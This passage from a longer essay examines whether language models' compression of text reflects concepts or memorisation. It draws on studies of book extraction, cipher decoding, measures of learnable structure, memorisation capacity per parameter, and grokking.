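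Chollet's view predicts that models will score well where training examples are dense and fail on unfamiliar problems, including ones that people find easy. A system that learned a new kind of task from a few examples, without prior training on thousands of similar tasks, would refute this view, and he designed the ARC puzzles to test for that ability. If he is right, models could still learn patterns much more general than stored sentences. They could also have some concepts, since someone who needs ten years to learn what a fork is in chess still ends up with the concept.

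### How much text comes back out

If models store text, researchers should be able to extract some of it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. The team gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They moved ten characters forward and repeated the test until the end of the book.

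They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. A passage at the threshold has a code length of about 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token, compared with about 3.75 bits per token for the web text in the earlier example.

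Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, memorised more than any other model tested. Researchers could extract from it only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books studied. But they could extract about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43% of it lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. For the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was below 0.4%.

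The team then tried to recover *Harry Potter* in a single run. Starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens, they had the model continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time, using a search for the most probable continuation. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also reports extracting full books, in select cases, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

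An exact match does not always show memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after it was collected. When the model continued a passage for ten tokens, it matched 7.5% of the passages it had seen and about 1.8% of those it had not, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

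The same paper contains some stronger evidence for the sceptics. Its researchers paired books that Llama had trained on with later books by the same authors, and found the most predictable passage in each later book, excluding quotations from older works. The 70B model gave these passages probabilities from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or about 1.8 to 1.4 bits per token. If a passage in the older book has a shorter code than the later book's most predictable passage, the author's style and subject are unlikely to explain it. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, although only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extraction can therefore miss most of what a model has memorised. However, the same method found almost no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*.

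### Why models store repeated passages

The minimum description length principle may explain why a model would store some passages and not others. At 3.75 bits per token, encoding a 50-token passage takes about 188 bits. Storing the passage takes roughly the same space, so it saves nothing if the passage occurs only once. If the passage occurs a thousand times in the training data, storing it once saves about 188,000 bits. Training does not do this calculation, but every copy of the passage adjusts the parameters in the same direction, while other text can soon undo the effect of a passage that appears only once.

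The extraction results fit this explanation. Cooper and colleagues could extract four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. These included verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear widely online. Duplication does not explain everything, since models of similar size differ widely in how much they memorise, even from books that all of them were probably trained on in full. Cooper and colleagues write that it is not fully understood why models memorise some texts and not others.

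These results fit the JPEG analogy badly. Chiang wrote that anyone looking for an exact quotation would get only an approximation, but Llama holds one novel almost word for word and hardly any of another. This unevenness is the legal scholar Matthew Sag's main objection to the analogy in *The Fallacy of Compression*. A JPEG or MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of information from every file, and the result can stand in for the original, but nobody can predict in detail which works a language model will retain. Sag accepts that "compression" is technically accurate, but says that "learning" or "abstraction" would be equally valid, and that the word "compression" doesn't specify how much detail survives. He is writing about copyright, in response to lawyers and journalists who say that models merely copy, so he doesn't ask whether models have concepts, but the same objection applies to inferring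 concepts from the word "learning".

Extraction shows that a model stores some text, but not that everything it does depends on stored text. An actor who knows *Hamlet* by heart may also understand it. A good compressor would store passages that recur exactly and use general regularities for the rest. To show that storage explains a model's performance, a sceptic would need to link its answers to particular stored passages, and most of the sums GPT-3 got right had no such passage behind them.

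### Accuracy follows frequency

A better argument for surface patterns comes from tasks in which how common a piece of text is should not matter. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages with a shift of 13. It got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when the answer was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its accuracy at reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% to 53%, when the answer was an unlikely sequence of words.

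GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. A cipher shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded one message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

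McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the way models are trained. By Bayes' rule, the best answer to a question is the one that maximises

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

A cipher question has only one correct answer, so how much an answer sounds like ordinary writing should make no difference. But if the model is unsure of the decoding, it tends to choose the possible answer that sounds most like ordinary writing.

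McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step, and found the same effect. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but a gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having it sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Both models are now old, so the results do not show how strong the effect is in current models.

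The results do not show that the models lacked the idea of shifting letters, although sceptics can fairly say that someone who had fully grasped it would do just as well when the answer made no sense. People also read bad handwriting better when the phrases are familiar, because they use what is likely to fill in what they can't make out. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for language models, not that models cannot solve them. GPT-4 decoded some of the jumbled sentences, which it could hardly have stored.

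### How abstract a pattern may be

GPT-4 might instead have stored pairs of words, since forum users have enciphered common words many times. This would still count as pattern matching, but so would a rule for shifting letters by any number. The phrase explains nothing until a sceptic says which patterns are allowed. For the cipher, different answers lead to different predictions:

| What the model has learned | What it should be able to decode |
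|---|---|
| Whole enciphered sentences | Only sentences that occurred in training |
| Pairs of plain and enciphered words | New sentences made of common words, with a shift of 13 |
| A table of letters for a shift of 13 | Any text, including invented names, with that shift |
| A rule for shifting by any number | Any text with any shift |

The first row cannot fully explain GPT-4's results. On ordinary sentences, o1 did about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13, which is hard to explain without something like the last row. Its lower scores on improbable sentences suggest that it applied the rule unreliably or combined it with less abstract guesses.

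Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, avoid the ambiguity by testing only what they call the strong hypothesis, that superficial regularities such as token co-occurrence and surface-level syntax can explain everything a model does. They reject it based on experiments with invented languages, but concede that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, essentially everything in their paper is pattern matching too. A sceptic who accepts patterns that abstract has conceded most of the argument, because a rule that treats all shift ciphers alike, works with any number and applies to new messages already meets much of the definition of a concept.

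## The case that it depends on which structure is compressed

Another view is that a system can compress data only if it is sensitive to some structure in them, and that the answer depends on whether that structure belongs to the subject matter or only to the way it is written down. A rule for shifting letters, for example, is abstract, but it is about spelling, so a model could follow it without knowing what any message means.

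Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler, whose laws shortened Brahe's planetary tables, with a stenographer who rewrites the same tables in shorthand, abbreviating recurring terms. Both compress the tables, but only Kepler can predict where Venus will be next month.

### What each code predicts

An invented example shows the difference in bits. An astronomer has recorded 1,000 positions of Venus in a table. Each entry takes up 20 bits, with 8 for wording that recurs throughout the table and 12 for the position itself, so the table takes up 20,000 bits. Shorthand removes the recurring wording and reduces the table to 12,000 bits, ignoring the short key to the shorthand. A law of motion takes 500 bits to state and needs 60 bits of starting values. Its predictions are slightly off, so each observation also needs a 3-bit correction, which makes the total 500 + 60 + 3,000 = 3,560 bits.

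| Code | Model, L(M) | Old observations, L(D\|M) | Total | Each new observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Model that stores the whole table | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Shorthand | about 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| Law of motion | 500 | 3,060 | 3,560 | 3 |

In shorthand, a new observation takes 12 bits, all of which encode the position. Before the astronomer looks through the instrument, the shorthand leaves all 2¹² = 4,096 positions possible, while the law narrows them to about 8. The model that stores the whole table encodes the old observations with no additional bits, the fewest possible, but it doesn't help predict the next one.

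Queloz and Beckmann express what a good model should achieve as a quantity to minimise:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

Here D stands for future data, and λ sets how much a short model matters compared with accurate predictions. When λ is 1, the formula has the same form as minimum description length. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law has reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying the particulars of one culture has reason to set it low.

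Learners can't train on future data, so they minimise the same quantity on past data. This is risky because a model can encode past data in few bits by using coincidences that won't continue. In the invented example, a learner would choose the stored table if λ were zero, but the law scores better once λ exceeds about 0.16. A preference for short models therefore protects against memorising, though not against shorthand, which would beat the law if λ were 18. The formula contains nothing about planets, so no value of λ can guarantee that a learner picks up the structure of their motion.

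### Understanding a domain

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding a domain, such as planetary motion, as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps predict and compress data from it. A mental model here is an internal representation whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. Understanding is deeper when the model is shorter, predicts better and covers more. Newton's understanding was deeper than Kepler's because Newton's laws also applied to moons, comets and tides.

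On this account, compression is a result of understanding, or its "representational shadow". The stenographer understands something too, namely the notation of the tables. We can then ask which domain a language model's compression reflects. A model that only counts which words follow which short sequences has picked up shallow structure in text. One that has learned English grammar has picked up much deeper structure, but still in text. One that predicts the end of a detective story by tracking who had a motive has picked up structure in the events the text describes.

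One objection is that a zip program compresses text without understanding anything. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does find real patterns, namely repeated strings and symbols that occur more often than others. These patterns support only shallow predictions about which characters come next, and the program has no information about the text's subject. This reply is consistent, but it makes half of their view nearly trivial. If any regularity counts as structure, then saying that compression reflects sensitivity to structure means little more than that a shorter code must exploit some regularity. A compression rate cannot show what the structure belongs to, which is the question that matters.

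It would be easy to conclude that structure in the world is always deep and structure in notation always shallow. Queloz and Beckmann argue against this using an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1913, Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective can replace them all. It is written A ↑ B and means "not both A and B". Since A ↑ A means "not A", the statement "A or B" becomes

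(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

The list of connectives is now as short as it can be, but nearly every statement is longer and harder to read. For everyday reasoning this is not worthwhile, because L(M) shrinks by less than L(D|M) grows. But for someone studying logic itself, it is a real discovery that one connective is enough. So a compression that only changes notation can be useless for one purpose and illuminating for another.

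This makes the view harder to apply to language models than to astronomers. Brahe's tables were about planets, so we know which structure Kepler needed to find. A language model's training data cover everything people write about, including language itself. A model could understand French grammar well and French cooking badly, and on this view there would be no single answer to whether it understands.

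### If understanding simply is compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defends the identity that Queloz and Beckmann reject. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on context. A logic teacher, for example, does not care whether a student can list the textbook's fonts.

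Wilkenfeld's best illustration also involves Sheffer's connective. A fellow graduate student had memorised an entire proof about a system of logic in which it was the only connective, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and some general methods, and can rebuild the rest. For Wilkenfeld, understanding is this ability to generate a lot from a little.

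Taken literally, this account seems to imply that the stenographer understands the planets better than Brahe, because he can produce the same positions from a shorter representation. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which someone finds a rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorises the rest. He says this would not improve their understanding, but he is defining understanding for people, and he thinks the kinds of compression people find useful generally do improve it. That defence is reasonable for people, but it gives us no reason to trust compression as a sign of understanding in a neural network, which can store and process symbol patterns that no person would use.

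Suppose that 22 noisy measurements roughly follow a quadratic curve. A more complicated curve, with powers up to the tenth, might fit them so closely that recording it takes less space than recording the quadratic and all 22 errors. Wilkenfeld concedes that, on his view, someone who only wanted to understand those 22 measurements would understand them better with the complicated curve. He adds that the quadratic would be better for understanding how the measurements fit into the wider world, because it predicts future data more accurately. This condition brings him close to Queloz and Beckmann, who also judge a model by future data. They still differ from him in treating the mental model as the understanding and compression as something the model makes possible. *Compressing Graphs* offers a compromise in which the content of understanding has the form of a graph, a network of connections,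 that can itself be compressed.

### Opaque understanding

Kepler's laws are short, while a large language model has billions of parameters that nobody can read. Queloz and Beckmann do not count this against the model, and use the term "opaque understanding" for high predictive power from a complex, illegible model. They place many deep-learning systems and large climate models in this category. Kepler and Newton had "elegant" understanding, which combines a simple model with accurate predictions. Historians often have "schematic" understanding, which uses simple models that predict only a little, such as a general account of how empires fall. Brahe had "nascent" understanding, a mass of records with little power to predict.

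They attribute the difference to what people use understanding for. We usually can't watch someone work for years before deciding whether to trust or learn from them, so we ask them to explain the principle or to say what would happen if something were different. Experts therefore need understanding that they can demonstrate quickly, and teachers need understanding compact enough to convey in speech. Both needs favour a few simple principles. Training that rewards only accurate prediction does not push a network towards such principles in this way.

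If this is right, a sceptic cannot infer from a network's size or illegibility that it has no concepts. However, the term "opaque understanding" assumes that the network has captured the structure of the domain, which is the point in dispute. A network full of shallow regularities could also predict well and be impossible to read. Reading Kepler's laws is enough to tell that they are about orbits, but researchers need another way to find out what an illegible model has captured.

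### How much structure a learner can extract

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much structure a learner can get from data. Loss is a poor measure of this because it measures how unpredictable the data remain after learning. A model might have a high loss because it learned little, or because it learned a lot about noisy data.

They divide the information in a dataset into two parts, for an observer with a limited amount of computing time. Let X be the dataset, and let T be the time limit. Every program P that can assign probabilities to datasets, and generate samples, within this limit is a candidate. The best one, P*, minimises

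|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The two parts are then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can extract, and H_T is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that still looks random. If the codes for Venus in the table above were the only candidates, the law would give the shortest total code, and the observations would contain 500 bits of structure and 3,060 bits of apparent randomness. An observer without enough time to calculate orbits would have to use shorthand and find almost no structure and 12,000 bits of apparent randomness.

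The time limit matters because a short program can produce data that look random to an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. The string has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and seed are enough to reproduce it, and an observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possibility. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to efficient programs, such a string has almost no epiplexity and nearly as much time-bounded entropy as a truly random one. The result assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

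Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes and estimate how much information each one absorbed. The easier method uses the loss curve and is based on prequential coding. For each piece of training data, they take the network's loss when it first processed that piece and subtract the finished network's loss on it. These differences add up to the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate would be a million bits. The area is large only when the loss declines over a long period of training. It is zero for random data, where the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, where the loss falls almost at once.

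The loss-curve method relies on a heuristic argument. In a more rigorous method, a student network learns from data generated by a teacher network, and the researchers add up how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at each step. The student-teacher method is usually two to ten times slower. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. With either method, the researchers choose the network that gives the shortest total code within the computing budget.

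They tried this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, one of 256 possible rules sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the models soon predicted perfectly, so the measured structure and randomness were both low. With rule 30, the loss did not fall, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the models extracted a lot of structure while much still looked random. The programs that generated the three datasets are short and almost identical, so a short program can generate data with a lot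 of structure to learn.

The researchers also compared web text, chess games and small photographs, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The photographs contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was random detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the most epiplexity, but this was still a tiny fraction of its total information. Most of a compressor's bits therefore encode details that it cannot predict.

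### More structure is not always the right structure

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". A 500-bit key to a shorthand would count as much as a 500-bit law of motion. Whether the structure helps with a task depends on whether the task involves the same structure, and epiplexity does not take the task into account.

Their own chess experiment shows this. They wrote out the same games in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves, which is straightforward. Models trained with the position first had a higher loss and extracted more structure. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on two further tasks. The models did about equally well on puzzles that asked for the best next move, but the extra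 structure helped those trained with the position first do much better at judging how far ahead one player was.

More structure can even be a sign that a model has missed a simpler explanation. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the intermediate rows. With enough computing power, writing out the rows suddenly gave a shorter total code, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to apply the rule step by step. A network that predicts the final row directly does not have time for this, so it must learn more and more about small patterns that move across the row and collide. By Queloz and Beckmann's standard, the network that extracted less structure may have had the deeper understanding. But the moving patterns are also real, and a network that groups them by how they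 behave might have useful concepts of them.

### How to tell which structure a model learned

One of Finzi and colleagues' experiments does show what the models learned. Each example began with a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others, with part of the table hidden. Then came a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. A model could look up the visible probabilities, but it had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. The researchers calculated the loss a model would reach by looking up the visible probabilities and guessing crudely at the rest, and the lower loss it would reach by doing both tasks well. The trained models reached the lower loss.

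The program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything, because it had the full table. Finzi and colleagues compare it to the author of a murder mystery, who can choose the culprit first, while the reader has to infer who did it. This supports Sutskever's claim that a good predictor may have to work out things that the text does not state. But the researchers could identify the method from the loss only because they had built the data and could calculate what loss each method would achieve, which nobody can do for ordinary writing.

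For ordinary writing, researchers need cases in which different structures lead to different predictions. The Venus example suggests two. If someone shuffles the table so that each position appears beside the wrong date, the shorthand still takes 12 bits per observation, but the law loses its advantage. If someone instead rewrites the original table in another language, the old shorthand loses its savings, but the law only needs a new format. A researcher could use these two changes to tell the codes apart without being able to read either. With a detective story, a researcher could change one clue and nothing else, so that a different guest must be guilty, and then retell the original story in completely different words. A model that follows the plot should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

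Queloz and Beckmann expect a system that understands a domain to make mistakes that reflect the limits of its model. An astronomer who believed that orbits were perfect circles would make larger errors for Mars than for Venus, because Mars's orbit is much less circular. Errors without such a pattern would suggest a collection of separate shortcuts. Researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to models trained on planetary orbits, testing whether a model that predicts the orbits well also uses the law behind them.

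When a model's behaviour still fits more than one explanation, researchers can narrow them down by looking for an internal state that represents the relevant property, such as a planet's speed or a suspect's motive, and changing it. If the model uses that state to predict, increasing the represented speed should move the planet's next predicted position further along its orbit.

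## Whether model size and training data rule out memorisation

If the training data contain far more information than a language model's parameters can hold, the model cannot have memorised all of it. We can establish this without looking inside the model. Whether we can infer that the model formed concepts instead depends on how much information a parameter can hold, and on what besides concepts would fit in the parameters.

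### Separating memorisation from generalisation

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) consider a model trained on the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" together with its 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply would reproduce the answer without having stored it. They therefore divide the information a model holds about its training data into generalisation, which concerns the process that produced the data, and *unintended memorisation*, which concerns the particular examples.

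In symbols, let X be the dataset, Θ the true process behind it and Θ̂ the trained model. H(X | Θ) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Θ. Unintended memorisation is then

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂).

Someone who knew everything about English would still not know which sentences went into the dataset. If the trained model reduces that uncertainty, it holds information specific to those sentences.

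Nobody knows the true process behind English, so Morris and colleagues use a *reference model* in its place and compare code lengths. A coder that has both models encodes each passage with whichever gives it the higher probability. The number of memorised bits in a passage *x* is therefore

log₂ p(x | trained model) − log₂ p(x | reference model),

or zero if that is negative. If the reference model needs 150 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 110, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it.

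The answer depends on the choice of reference model. If the reference model had not learned chess notation, ordinary skill at it would look like memorisation. For text, Morris and colleagues use either a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset or the model with the lowest loss, which can be much larger. These models were also trained on the passage being tested, along with far more text. If the reference model had memorised the passage too, the method would miss the memorisation.

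### How many bits a parameter can hold

Random data contain nothing to generalise, so measuring memorisation on them doesn't require a reference model. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and each string 704 bits. If a trained model encodes its training strings in fewer than 704 bits each, the whole reduction is due to memorisation.

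They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of these strings. The total memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete strings. Averaged over the models, capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter in bf16, a format that gives each parameter 16 bits, and 3.83 in the 32-bit format fp32. The paper's headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the space for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra 16 bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best way to store the strings.

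Other researchers have found lower capacities. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) obtained 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on all but their smallest datasets. They report that Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies, measured about 2 bits when the models saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimate 0.5 to 1 bit, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimate about 0.785 bits.

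| Study | What the models memorised | What counted | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | Every bit saved, even on half-learned strings | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Information about people's attributes | 2 (1,000 exposures) or 1 (100) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, each linking two entities | Facts, with the model required to get all of them right | 2.04 to 2.19 |
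| Song and Ye | A random answer to each random four-token prompt | Bits saved on the answer only | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 binary digits | Strings with at least 90% of digits predicted correctly | 0.5 to 1 |

Training length explains part of the spread, as Allen-Zhu and Li's two figures show. Basareh and colleagues gave each fact up to 40,000 exposures and searched widely for good training settings. Nguyen and colleagues made some strings far more common than others, so their 12-layer models were trained on the rarest of 100,000 strings only about 40 times. Song and Ye used two methods that tend to work against exact storage: strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

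The number of bits per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. In Basareh and colleagues' largest experiment, the model had to learn 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, such as which entity is the "capital" of which. Picking one entity out of 16,640 takes about 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned them all had about 321,000 parameters, or 2.18 bits per parameter. All but 4,617 of these parameters were in the table that assigns a list of numbers to each token. Researchers often leave this table out when they report model size, but doing so here would give more than 150 bits per parameter, which is impossible for a 16-bit number. The table must therefore have held much of the information.

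### What would fit and what would not

Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over the training data, that is

28.8 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

At 3.75 bits per token, the rate in the earlier web-text example, storing all the training text would take about 2,000 times the available space. Duplicates in the data reduce the space needed, but they would have to make up more than 99.9% of the text for it all to fit.

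The capacity estimate comes from models hundreds of times smaller, so it could be wrong for this one. But even if all 16 bits of every parameter stored text, the model would hold only 0.009 bits per token. The lowest of the 2026 estimates gives 0.0003 bits per token. All of these figures are too low for the model to hold a complete copy of its training data.

A coder with no model needs 15.6 bits to encode a token. A language model that reduces this to 3.75 bits saves about 12 bits per token. If it does so with 0.002 stored bits per token, each stored bit saves about 6,000 bits across the training data. The model must therefore mostly hold information that it can use repeatedly.

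Reusable information need not be conceptual, though. For example, knowing that "pepper" follows "salt and" is useful thousands of times. Storing a common three-token sequence, with 16 bits for each token and 16 for a probability, would take 64 bits, so the 29 billion bits would have room for about 450 million sequences. A real network does not keep such a table, but the calculation shows that shallow statistics would fit easily.

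The model also has room to memorise selected passages. At about 188 bits per 50-token passage, it could store 150 million of them if it held nothing else. That is as much text as 77,000 novels of 100,000 tokens, but only 0.05% of the training data. The near-complete copy of a Harry Potter novel that researchers extracted from Llama is therefore consistent with the capacity limit. A memorised benchmark would be too, since ten thousand test questions of 100 tokens each would take up about 0.01% of the space. The capacity argument therefore cannot rule out that a model has seen a particular test before.

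Evidence about the average passage comes from membership tests, which use a model's loss on a passage to judge whether it was in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well these tests work, using models trained on datasets of different sizes. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 171 million training passages, the formula predicted a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, and the measured score was 0.546. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, it predicts that the test will do no better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model had 1,875 tokens per parameter. If the formula holds at that size, the model has kept almost nothing specific to a typical passage, though it may have kept more of popular ones.

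Models can sometimes memorise material they have read only once. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on random strings and, after 40,000 steps, replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. The researchers call this improvement with practice meta-memorisation. Because the strings had no content to understand, rapid learning of new material is by itself weak evidence of concepts.

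### What happens when storage runs out

If a model can't store all its training data, training should push it towards something other than memorisation. Double descent is often cited as a sign of this change. A model's loss on unseen text can rise as the training set approaches the largest size the model can memorise, even though more data would be expected to lower the loss. The loss can then fall again as the training set grows further. A similar rise and fall can appear when the model grows and the dataset stays the same.

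Morris and colleagues looked for the turning point in models trained on deduplicated web passages of 64 tokens. The loss on unseen passages began to fall once the training data exceeded the model's capacity, at around 100,000 passages, depending on the model's size. This is close to the expected number. At 3.75 bits per token, a 64-token passage takes 240 bits, so the model with a capacity of 25 million bits reaches its capacity after about 105,000 passages.

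When trained on very small datasets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but when trained on large ones, they completed training passages no more often than unseen passages. The remaining exact matches came from text that was easy to predict.

Morris and colleagues mention a theory that would explain the turning point. In this theory, a model with spare capacity can treat each passage separately, and memorising is the easiest way to lower the loss. Once its capacity is full, the model has to save space by using the same information for several passages, and that information also helps with new ones. The theory fits the data, but the shared information could be anything from a common phrase to a grammatical rule.

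Lack of space may also not be enough to make a model learn a rule that would save space. Basareh and colleagues made some of their random facts symmetrical, so that if *a* was a sibling of *b*, *b* was also a sibling of *a*. A model that used this rule would have about half as much to remember. With 360 facts or more, the symmetrical facts needed a smaller model than the unstructured ones, but only when the researchers tuned many training settings, including weight decay. When they tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, the models needed the same width for both kinds of data.

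### Grokking

In grokking, described earlier, a single network memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. Morris and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the change they saw between models trained on small datasets and models trained on large ones. Both are shifts from memorisation to generalisation, but grokking in the usual sense occurs as one model continues training on the same dataset.

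Researchers usually study it with modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of all such divisions for a given prime number and tested them on the other half. A network can memorise the training half, but it needs something like the rule for division to do well on the test half.

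For the prime 113, there are 12,656 possible divisions, so the training half has 6,328. Each answer takes about 6.85 bits, or 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to store all the training answers. The simplest version of the capacity theory predicts that models below this size must find the rule, while larger ones will memorise first and perhaps grok later.

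Song and Ye, by contrast, found that very small models learned neither half. Somewhat larger models did well on both halves at about the same time, even when they were well past the size needed to store the list. Grokking began only in still larger models. So a model with plenty of room does not necessarily memorise examples before it generalises.

They explain this by the relative speeds of memorisation and generalisation. To time memorisation on its own, they trained each model on random answers containing as many bits as the real ones, and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until it got 99% of them right. To time generalisation, they counted the epochs until a model trained on real divisions reached 99% on the test half. Larger models did both faster, but memorisation sped up more. Small models generalise faster than they memorise, so there is no delay. Models large enough to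 memorise faster than they generalise get the training half right first and the test half later.

Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the model size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), though the predicted size was typically 48% too large. From the same trends, Song and Ye calculated that no model of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. This was roughly right but somewhat low, since they found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199.

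The numbers don't carry over to language, because modular division has one exact rule and no noise, and the training settings were chosen for these small networks. The objection to the common practice of inferring memorisation from spare capacity does carry over, because a model doesn't need to be short of capacity to generalise. The result also complicates the earlier finding that networks become simpler as they grok, since a model that learns the rule straight away may never have held the longer solution.

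### Which comes first in language

Researchers can measure whether a language model learns particular examples or categories first if they know exactly what there is to learn. For *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language with six categories of ten words each, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence has one word from each category. The words from A to E always come in that order, and the U word comes either before or after them.

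A model that knows nothing gives each of the 60 words the same probability at each of six positions, so a sentence costs

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

A model that has learned the categories and their order, but has no memory of particular sentences, needs one bit for the position of the U word and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six words:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits.

No model can average fewer than 20.93 bits over all the sentences the grammar allows. A model that encodes its training sentences in fewer bits must contain information about which sentences were in the training data.

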